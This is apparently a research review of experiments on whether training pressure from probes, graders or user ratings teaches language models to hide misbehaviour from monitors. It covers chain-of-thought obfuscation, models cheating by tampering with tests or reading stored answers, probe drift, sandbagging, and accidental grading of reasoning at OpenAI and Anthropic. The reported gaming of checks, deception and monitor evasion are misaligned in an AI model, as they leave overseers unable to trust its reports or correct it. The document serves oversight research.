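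Other parts of a real training process could raise or lower the risk of evasion. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is, whereas real ratings also reward solving the user's problem, so the detector's result would make up a smaller share of the total reward. But Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and a strong penalty was one of the main things that kept their own models honest.

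### The missing test with human raters

Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no experiment that trained a model on ratings people gave while seeing a probe's readings. The closest result was *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), in which a probe supplied the preference labels for training. People then compared the finished model's answers with those of other models, but they saw no probe readings, and their choices were not used for training.

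Researchers could run a first test on human volunteers without a commercial chatbot, because DolusChat and its code are public. They could replace the simulated labeller with the volunteers, show half of them the detector's warnings, and train one model on each group's choices. They would have to hide the background facts from the volunteers, who could otherwise spot the lies without the detector.

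## Experiments that penalize reasoning text or only the output

In the lie-detector experiments, the models that learned to evade a detector had been trained on labels influenced by that detector. Showing probe readings to users could also weaken monitors that don't affect the ratings. The best evidence for this comes from several chain-of-thought experiments, in which penalizing only a model's answers also made its reasoning less informative.

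### A penalty on the reasoning itself

Bowen Baker and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, described in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). They were training a reasoning model, similar to o1 and o3-mini, on programming tasks in which it had to make a partly written program pass a set of automatic tests. It could write the missing code or cheat by tampering with the tests. During training it discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly every task, and the team had to patch both.

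The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. One version received only the model's actions, such as edits and commands, while another also received its chain of thought. The second version caught far more of the cheating, and the first caught almost nothing that the second missed. The model often wrote explicitly in its chain of thought that it was about to cheat.

The team then added the monitor to the reward, so that the model lost points whenever its reasoning looked suspicious. This model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. The worked example for the deception light also has less deception overall and much lower recall.

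In this part of the study, the monitor read only the chain of thought, not the actions. OpenAI notes that the cheating in its example was possible only because the monitor couldn't see the edits, which would have revealed the cheating. A developer with good logs of its chatbot's actions would therefore be in a better position than this monitor.

OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models. It said light pressure can improve a model, but urged extreme caution because it is hard to tell when a model starts hiding its intentions. A company that wants to show users presentable reasoning could have a separate model summarize it, as OpenAI did with o1. This advice protects the reasoning only if pressure on the answers does not spread to it.

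### Penalizing only the answer

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, tested whether it does spread, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One of their tasks was a logic puzzle about which objects set off a detector. The model lost points for using the word "detector" in its answer. It could use the word freely in its reasoning, but in some runs the word disappeared from there too.

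In another task, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit it to a program that checked the answer. The researchers had changed the stored answer by a random amount, so the model could pass reliably only by cheating, either by reading the answer from the program or by altering the program. The program stored the answer under the name "ground truth", and the researchers penalized that phrase in the model's explanations of its commands. The phrase almost disappeared from the model's reasoning as well, but the model kept reading the stored answer and passed just as often.

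A penalty on one phrase might make the model less likely to write it anywhere, so the team also tried a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which penalized explanations that mentioned reading the program. The model again mentioned this less often in its reasoning, even though the judge had no access to that reasoning.

The team called the effect feedback spillover. Their follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025), analyses its causes and tests two remedies.

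### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

One cause is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may learn to make all its text look safe.

The other cause is that a model writes its output after its reasoning, and each word depends on the words before it. If the reasoning mentions reading the stored answer, the explanation is more likely to mention it too, so such reasoning tends to lead to penalties.

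An example with invented numbers shows how strongly a penalty on the output can affect the reasoning. Suppose the model earns 1 point for solving the task, which it always does, and loses 1 point if its explanation mentions the stored answer. The explanation mentions it 60% of the time when the reasoning did, and 10% of the time when the reasoning did not. The model then averages 0.4 points when its reasoning mentions the stored answer and 0.9 points when it doesn't. Training therefore makes the model mention the stored answer less often in its reasoning, even though the penalty applies only to the explanation.

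This second mechanism would work even if the reasoning and the answer came from separate models. It depends on how strongly frank reasoning predicts a frank answer. If the explanation mentioned the stored answer equally often after both kinds of reasoning, both would receive the same average reward, and this mechanism would put no pressure on the reasoning.

### Three environments

Drori and colleagues tested the effect in three environments, using a different Qwen model in each and averaging the results over ten runs:

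- **Terminal puzzle (Qwen3-8B).** As in the research note, the model has to read the stored answer from the checking program. The penalty applies to the word "verifier" in one version and to a judge's verdict in another.
- **Polynomials (Qwen-14B).** The model factors the derivative of a polynomial and loses points if its output contains the fully expanded derivative.
- **Questions with hints (Qwen3-4B).** The correct answer is random, but a hint in the prompt reveals it. The model loses points for mentioning the hint in its output.

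The team ran the same check on the chain of thought but did not use the result in training. The detection rate is the share of chains of thought in which the check found the penalized content. In the terminal puzzle and the hint questions, a model can succeed reliably only by using the stored answer or the hint, so the detection rate for successful answers is roughly the monitor's recall.

| Task and penalty | Detection rate with the penalty | Detection rate with the penalty and both remedies | Training reward with both remedies |
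|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal puzzle, penalized word | about 0% | about 85% | about 1.0, as without them |
| Terminal puzzle, judge | 6% | 21% | 0.53, compared with 0.45 without them |
| Polynomials | near 0% | about 26% | about 1.0, as without them |
| Questions with hints | much lower than without a penalty | about the same as without a penalty | close to 0 |

In the judge version, the monitor detected the behaviour in only 17% of cases even without a penalty. The penalty reduced this by about two-thirds, to 6%.

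The polynomial result is weaker evidence of obfuscation than it looks, because the monitor searched for the expanded derivative and the model had in fact stopped writing it. In a discussion of the paper, its authors agreed that this shows a large change in how the model reasons, but not obfuscation. The terminal puzzle and the hint questions are better evidence, because the model kept doing what its reasoning no longer mentioned.

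### Two remedies and what they cost

Each remedy addresses one of the two causes. The first, which the team calls "mind and face", uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. Training that changes the answer model's wording then doesn't change the weights that produce the reasoning.

The second, reward targeting, changes the training update. In simplified form, the ordinary update is

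update = (task reward + penalty) × (gradient for reasoning + gradient for answer)

Each gradient shows how to make that piece of text more likely, and the penalty is a negative number. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one of which is penalty × gradient for reasoning. This term discourages reasoning that leads to penalized answers. Reward targeting removes it:

update = task reward × gradient for reasoning + (task reward + penalty) × gradient for answer

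In the example with invented numbers, frank reasoning and other reasoning would now both earn 1 point, so training would not favor either.

The remedies worked well together on the terminal puzzle and the polynomial task, but not on the questions with hints. On those questions, each remedy kept the reasoning informative but reduced the training reward, and using both brought the reward close to zero. A developer might have to choose between a model that performs well and one whose reasoning is worth monitoring.

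Separate models also need more computing power. In the discussion under *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, the team put the upper limit at twice the usual amount. Its own runs took 30% longer, though it hadn't tried to make them efficient. A smaller answer model might reduce the extra computing, because its task is easier.

Reward targeting would be awkward for a chatbot trained on user ratings because it requires separate scores for the task and the penalty, and a thumbs-down from a user who sees a warning light combines the two. A company could estimate how much the light affects ratings with the randomized test described earlier. It could also train the reasoning only on rewards other than user ratings, such as whether a program runs.

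### Shah's caveats

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, raised caveats about the research note by lukemarks and colleagues. The cheating was easy and needed little or no reasoning. The researchers used only one cheating task, so the model could have learned habits specific to it. They had also designed the reward to cause obfuscation and sabotaged the task so that only cheating earned points.

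Shah also didn't find the results very alarming. With the judge's penalty, the score for talking about the cheating in the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, but the pass rate also fell, from 93.8% to 82.6%. This could mean that models trained with such penalties don't perform well enough to be worth using, or that the penalty reduced the cheating itself.

Marks accepted the caveats but replied that these runs lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the score in the reasoning fell further, to 0.05, while the pass rate was 87%. Longer training may therefore strengthen the effect and recover some of the lost performance. Shah had also asked how hard the team had to look for the effect, and Marks said the two penalized terms were the first it tried, although the judge took a few attempts to set up.

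Tomek Korbak, another commenter, expected spillover to be weaker in larger models and those with more reasoning training. Such models may treat the reasoning and the answer as different kinds of text, which would let them reason frankly and still answer discreetly.

The follow-up paper addresses some of these points by adding two tasks and using models of up to 14 billion parameters, though all the models are from the Qwen family. The tasks in which the model hides something are still designed so that the hidden step is easy and necessary. Drori and colleagues say their results are consistent with earlier findings that models don't seem to hide reasoning they need for a task.

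A chatbot might need a chain of thought to plan a complicated fraud, but it can tell many lies without one, such as falsely claiming that all the tests passed. Shah's point that the cheating was easy is therefore not very reassuring about a deception light.

Shah's point about the sabotaged task may matter more. Other research, cited by Yan and Hewitt in a paper discussed below, attributes obfuscation to conflict between the reward for the reasoning and the reward for the output. For example, a rule against mentioning cheating creates a conflict if only cheating earns points, but a rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters doesn't, because the model can still say in capitals that it will cheat. A chatbot would have little to gain by evading its probes if users rewarded candour, but the conflict would arise if they gave their best ratings to lies.

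### Flawed rewards without a penalty

A company could avoid penalties and still end up with uninformative reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that contradicted their instructions, without penalizing any kind of reasoning or wording. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model scored pairs of responses that people liked equally, and it received the highest reward for favouring Google's Gemini over Anthropic's Claude. In a programming task, the model received a reward only if its program passed some tests and failed others.

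By the end of training, the models pursued the flawed reward in 87% of their answers. Control models trained on correct rewards gave such answers 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases on average. In the first task, a model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write an answer three times the limit.

User ratings can be flawed in a similar way, since a company may want honesty while its users reward pleasing falsehoods. If the result carries over, a chatbot could learn to produce entirely dutiful-looking reasoning and then tell users such falsehoods, whether or not they see probe readings. Part of any decline in the chain of thought's reliability would then come from the ratings themselves.

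But this differs from the obfuscation in OpenAI's experiment, where a model revealed its cheating until the penalty taught it not to. Yan and Hewitt's models mostly never revealed theirs. Two of the three tasks also needed very little reasoning to exploit, because a model only had to write more or shift a score.

Changing the training improved detection far more than using a stronger monitor, which helped only a little. Yan and Hewitt had another language model compare high- and low-scoring answers and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained a new copy of the model, adding this description to the prompt for half of the answers it generated. The model learned to state the real aim in its reasoning, and the monitor's average detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also increased, especially in the task with paired responses.

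A company could try this with user ratings, and the description might show that users prefer answers that keep the light off. That would help the developer, but training would also teach the model about the light.

### Evidence from larger models

The evidence from large commercial models is more encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked monitorability through two of the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs, using 13 evaluations. Monitorability did not fall materially during either run, and it rose in the early steps.

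OpenAI nevertheless lists indirect pressure as a risk. A model may reach high-scoring answers more easily if it avoids reasoning that can lead to low-scoring ones, which is how frank reasoning becomes rarer in the example above. The company also found very low monitorability in a test of reasoning about sycophancy. This is a concern for a chatbot trained on user ratings because such training can make it sycophantic, as the GPT-4o update showed.

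Two training runs from 2025 can't settle the question for current models. Spillover may explain why GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable, but other explanations are possible. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, but found no clear reduction in their monitorability.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this difficulty as a reassuring limitation of frontier models. This limitation should make deliberate concealment harder, but spillover does not require the model to control its reasoning, because the training update changes the reasoning directly.

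### From reasoning text to activations

These experiments monitored text, while a probe reads activations, so only some of their lessons apply to a displayed probe.

While a chatbot writes an answer, its activations depend on everything it has already written, including its reasoning. If the reasoning spells out a plan to lie about the tests, the deception probe's reading on the answer will probably be higher than if the reasoning never mentions them. The light that shows users this reading would then come on more often after frank reasoning, users would press thumbs-down, and training would make frank reasoning rarer. The light could therefore cause a company to lose some of its ability to monitor the model's chain of thought, even if users never saw the reasoning and nobody graded it.

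The role of shared weights is less clear. Reasoning and answers are both text, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in one can easily avoid it in the other. Training on user ratings also changes the model's activations, but the policy gradient does not specifically push them toward lower probe readings.

Reward targeting could protect a probe only indirectly, by keeping the penalty from changing the reasoning. A developer could remove the term for the reasoning from the training update, but activations have no separate term to remove.

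Information may also be harder to remove from activations than from text. A model can copy a stored answer without mentioning it in its reasoning, but the information has to pass through its activations. A held-out probe might therefore still detect the copying after the chain of thought has stopped revealing it, but only if the probe reads a direction that still carries the information. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a probe could still perfectly distinguish genuine reasoning from reasoning written for show after training that had used the probe as a filter. But apparently nobody has measured how penalizing only the answers affects a probe's recall.

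Separate models for reasoning and answers could protect a probe more directly. If the probe reads only the reasoning model and user ratings train only the answer model, a thumbs-down cannot change the weights that the readings depend on. But the probe would miss any lie that the answer model added, and if users liked those lies, their ratings would encourage more of them.

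## Experiments that use probes as a reward

Some researchers have put a probe's readings directly into the reward, which should usually create much stronger pressure to evade the probe than users' ratings would. In several experiments, the model's behaviour improved and the probe still worked afterwards. In others, the model learned to misbehave in ways the probe didn't detect, and one study found that the same text produced lower readings after training.

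### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The interpretability company Goodfire has used probes to make a model hallucinate less, meaning that it states fewer falsehoods as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as follows:

1. One probe locates the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
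2. If a claim looks false, the model sees it again in a separate conversation and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. A further probe grades the retraction or correction.
4. That grade, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, becomes the reward.

The team trained the probes on labels from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. Using Gemini for every reward would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,800. Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to use probes as a reward.

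The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the whole system, with the probes running and the model writing 32 replies about each suspect claim so that the probes can pick the best. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting the model's retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. Another 13 came from replies that resolved a false claim, and only 10 came from the model itself becoming more accurate. The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

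Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result. It advertises the 58% figure to customers in *Large Language Models* and offers its methods through its Silico platform, which it presents in *Build AI models the way you write software*.

The team found little sign that the model had gamed the reward. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. To check the grading probes, the team used them to pick the best of 32 replies, once with readings from the original model and once with readings from the trained one. The share of successful corrections and retractions was almost the same with both sets of readings. This suggests the probes still ranked replies well, but the check covered a single training run and the probes could still have missed some bad replies. A separate set of probes for false claims, which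 were not part of the reward, detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model then corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, learning the desired behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes. They add that this could change with more training.

### Readings from a frozen copy

During training, the team ran the grading probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the learning model's text. As with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, the learning model could therefore lower a reading only by writing different text.

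*Drop the Act* also ran its probe on a frozen copy of the model. The probe was trained to detect padding, meaning reasoning that a model writes after it could already give the right answer, and heavily padded responses earned no reward. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe's readings rated 73% of the resulting reasoning on programming problems as faithful, compared with 49% after ordinary training. A new probe trained on the updated model gave nearly the same readings as the old probe on the frozen copy. But the researchers ran each condition only once, and the final model solved slightly fewer programming problems than the one trained without the padding filter (18% against 21%).

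A company could also take a deception light's readings from a frozen copy of the model. If users compared two candidate models, the same sentence would get the same reading whichever model wrote it, so users' choices could not favour a model whose activations happened to keep the light off. But the company would have to run a second model on every answer. In *Drop the Act*, scoring one programming answer took about 0.3 seconds of computing.

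The copy also has only the information that the original model had. Suppose a later model learns during training that a product has a fault, but tells a customer it has none. The copy has no information about the fault, so its activations may show no sign of a lie. A probe on the live model might detect this lie, but the probe's readings can drift.

### Penalizing a model for cheating on tests

*Steering RL Training* (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without a safeguard, the trained model cheated in 79% of its answers. The researchers subtracted points whenever a probe flagged an answer as cheating. With this penalty, the cheating rate was 0% after all three training runs, even though the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly.

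An artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, because the model learned to cheat in one of its three runs. The researchers suggested that the probe might be responding to early signs of cheating. They also saw hints of evasion across all the monitors they tried, as accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end in the few runs where the model learned to cheat, but changed little in the others.

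Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less encouraging results in a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In most runs with a probe penalty, the model learned to cheat. They ran each condition ten times and trained for twice as long. They also trained the main probe on other datasets instead of examples from the same task, which is closer to the situation of a company that doesn't know in advance how its model will misbehave.

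The artificial monitor with 90% accuracy now did better than the probe. Its errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn, whereas a real probe repeats the same kinds of mistakes. A company therefore can't predict how well a probe will hold up from its accuracy before training.

At first, the cheating models evaded the probe through the wording of their answers. Once cheating was common, their activations changed as well. Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the trained model and the original one, and the trained model's probe readings were lower by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. No gradient passed through the probe, so the drop is evidence for the indirect drift that theory predicts.

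The penalty itself seems to have caused the drift. When the team discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, some models still learned to cheat, but the readings did not drift.

The probe can also lose accuracy when the penalty suppresses cheating. The team trained another probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs without a monitor. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty based on this probe, the model did not learn to cheat and the readings did not drift. In seven new runs, the penalty also suppressed cheating, but the readings drifted by 0.32. A developer who checked only the model's behaviour would have missed this drift.

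Under weak penalties, the models learned to cheat anyway, without first learning to evade the probe. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to produce more drift. Under the harshest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. If few users heeded a deception light, it would probably act like a weak penalty.

### Ordinary training can damage a probe too

A probe can get worse even if nobody uses it in training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, to respond less offensively to toxic online comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and either a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the least and most toxic. The researchers then used preference training to make the model favour the less toxic of the two.

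They then measured the AUROC of several probes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic reply gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
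| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. All three methods reduced this, but the text classifier, which never used activations, damaged the probes the most. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices encourages a model to keep the features that the probe reads, because it needs them to tell good replies from bad ones. This is a guess based on one noisy run per method, and the toxicity rates come from only 100 test comments. Still, if a deception probe got worse after a company started showing its readings to users, the display would not necessarily be the cause.

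The probe chose among replies written by the original model, based on that model's activations. As with a frozen copy, the model being trained could not gain anything by changing its own activations. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz let gradients pass through the probe while training the model on toxic comments. This barely reduced toxicity, from 38% of replies without the probe to 35% with it. The probes used in training had a slightly lower AUROC afterwards (0.94–0.96) than after training without them (0.97), but newly trained probes worked about as well as before.

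Wehner and Fritz also review stress tests by other researchers, which found that after training, models could evade some activation monitors but not others.

### How well honesty pays

These results differ partly because honest behaviour was much easier in some experiments than in others. The rewards used by Wong and colleagues show why this matters. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all, and an answer lost 3 points if the monitor flagged it. Cheating always passes the tests, so against a monitor that is right 90% of the time it earns

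3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

where the last term is the cost of false alarms. Honesty therefore pays better. But if honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, they also earn 0.8, and the model has no reason to prefer them. At a success rate of 49%, they earn 1.67.

The model started with success rates of 20% on the team's hard problems and 49% on its easy ones. It was less likely to learn to cheat on the easy problems, with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems and in 60% of runs on the easy ones.

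Goodfire's model could always earn a good grade easily and honestly by retracting a claim it was unsure about. Wong and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination, but their task rewarded biographies for containing many facts, so leaving out a doubtful fact lowered the score. Their basic probe penalty had no effect, and their best version of the method reduced hallucination by only 9%. The probe caught 68% of the false biographies in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was learning to hallucinate.

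A medical task from the same study more closely resembles user ratings. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's diagnosis and half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong one. The basic probe penalty again had no effect. The team then used easier questions, lowered the probe's threshold and discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Together, these changes reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. However, the correct answer always earned a higher reward than the flattering one, and chatbot users don't always rate correct answers higher.

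### Fixed and updated probes

A fixed probe that reads a frozen copy of the model always gives the same text the same reading. If it reads the model being trained instead, it can gradually stop measuring what it is supposed to measure, even though the probe itself stays fixed.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how large this effect can be when gradients pass through the probe. The researchers trained models to comply less with harmful requests. With fixed probes, the readings soon looked safe, but the models kept complying. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially. The same method raised another model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Newly trained probes still detected dishonesty almost perfectly afterwards (AUROC 0.98–0.99).

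The safer behaviour was sometimes odd. When asked how to make a bomb, one model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other harmful requests often led to garbled text. The probe readings indicated what to avoid, but not what a good answer would look like.

Updating a probe can correct for activations that have moved, but it may not help with new kinds of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained a lie detector on old examples, and it caught no more of a trained model's lies than the original had. A company would probably need new examples of its chatbot's lies to keep a displayed probe accurate.

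### When the telltale words disappear

A probe reads activations, but it may depend heavily on what the text says. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested probes that detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as a revealing system prompt or the model's own reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

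The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On these models, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.89 when the probe had access to all the text. The corresponding figures for the bias probe were 0.58 and 0.74.

This experiment did not train any model to evade a probe, but it suggests that a change of wording alone could keep a deception light off. The experiments on reasoning text showed that a penalty on answers can stop a model from mentioning its cheating in its reasoning. A deception probe that depended on such mentions would then give lower readings even if the model cheated as much as before. A frozen copy would not help, because it reads the same text.

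A held-out probe that relied on the same words would fail at the same time. Wong and colleagues found this kind of shared weakness among language models used to judge cheating. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three other judges not used in training.

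## Accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the experiments described so far, researchers connected a monitor to the reward on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their training had mistakenly rewarded models partly on their chain of thought. Both companies had meant to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, because training pressure on it can teach a model to hide its intentions, as OpenAI's 2025 experiment showed. The mistakes went unnoticed through several releases, and the companies had trouble working out how much harm the mistakes had done.

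### OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI announced its mistake on 7 May 2026. According to the online news post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. The fullest outside assessment is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood received a draft of OpenAI's post before publication, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

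The graders are language models that read a transcript of another model's work and give it a score that feeds into the reward. Some of them accidentally had access to the chain of thought as well as the rest of the transcript. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI discovered this when it built a system that automatically detects such grading and ran it on past training runs.

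OpenAI then looked for damage. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly, so seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. The company reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that the grading had not affected Instant's monitorability score.

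The score, called g-mean², comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 evaluations. Guan, Wang and colleagues released the code for computing it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The score is a monitor's recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of harmless cases would score 0.76.

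Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the grading probably did little harm. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern about deploying these models that news of the mistake would otherwise have raised. This is one person's judgement, and it depends on some trust in OpenAI. The reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

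### Losses that an average score can miss

The remaining 20% mostly concerns rare disclosures. The reviewer imagined a model that mentions a power-seeking goal in its chain of thought in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and a grader that gives a worse score only in those cases. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

Neither of OpenAI's checks would necessarily reveal this. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of trajectories because their prompts differ, nobody could pick out an additional 0.1% caused by the reasoning. The monitorability score would hardly change either. Suppose the evaluations contain 2,000 cases of misbehaviour and a monitor catches 80% of them, including two that it catches only because the model reveals such a goal. Without those disclosures, recall would fall to 79.9%, well within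 the margin of error of around 2 percentage points. The actual evaluations may contain no such cases.

The same thing could happen with a deception light. If one of the chatbot's 100 lies hides something very dangerous, and the probe stops detecting that lie, recall falls only from 80% to 79%.

How likely this is depends on how much training a model needs before it stops making a rare disclosure. In Redwood's scenario, the grader punishes a disclosure in 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review mistakenly gives 1.5 in 10,000.) If the whole training run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed it might have, even this small share would contain about 150 million. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as commercially sensitive. The reviewer called it the most important fact missing from the post.

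OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and they did not produce the changes OpenAI was looking for. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought that rare admissions of bad intentions might change much faster or slower under training.

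The reviewer put the chance that the grading had suppressed something like this at roughly 3%. Even if it had, monitoring would probably still have caught harmful actions, because the model would have had to plan them in its reasoning. The grading would mainly have removed evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models might also learn not to mention such goals, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones.

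### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem a month earlier. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, reported that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases a preference model, a type of reward model, also received the reasoning. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

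This was at least the third time a Claude model's reasoning had reached the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In the other, Anthropic trained Opus 4 with its reasoning exposed, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. The Opus 4 case came to light through the model's pilot risk report, which Anthropic (2025) finalized in October 2025 after an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR.

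In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. During training of the next Opus model, two separate errors caused its reasoning to be graded. A company's statement that it keeps a monitor out of training is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has checked the training.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, revised the 8% figure and added newer models. The company admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. The estimates are lower bounds. The last column of the table shows the chance that a person inspecting 100 randomly chosen episodes would find at least one exposed episode.

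| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Redwood had argued in the spring that Anthropic could easily have avoided the problem. It said that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have revealed the error, and that someone should have been able to notice it in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours. By its estimate, a process that caught most faulty training tasks in advance might have taken a couple of weeks of work. With the revised figures, the estimate of 100 samples still looks right for Mythos Preview, but for Opus 4.6 an auditor would have needed about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding the error. Anthropic now aims to keep the share of affected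 samples below 0.1%, according to a news item on Webull. At that level, an audit of 100 samples would find the error only about one time in ten.

Redwood's broader criticism was that if a company can't be sure that training went as planned, it also can't be sure that its safety tests mean what it thinks they mean. Redwood guessed that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning by accident, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It expects this problem to get worse as AI systems take over more of the development work. But it acknowledged that Anthropic didn't rely much on the chain of thought in its safety case and may have been more careful with what it did rely on.

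The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's disclosure followed within weeks. The next day, OpenAI (2026) said on X that it was improving its internal checks and its real-time detection of accidental grading of reasoning.

### Did the errors change Claude's reasoning?

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One worrying sign came from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models succeeded roughly 0% of the time. By August, according to thezvi's summary, Anthropic believed the leaks had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, but saw no evidence that they had made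 it less faithful.

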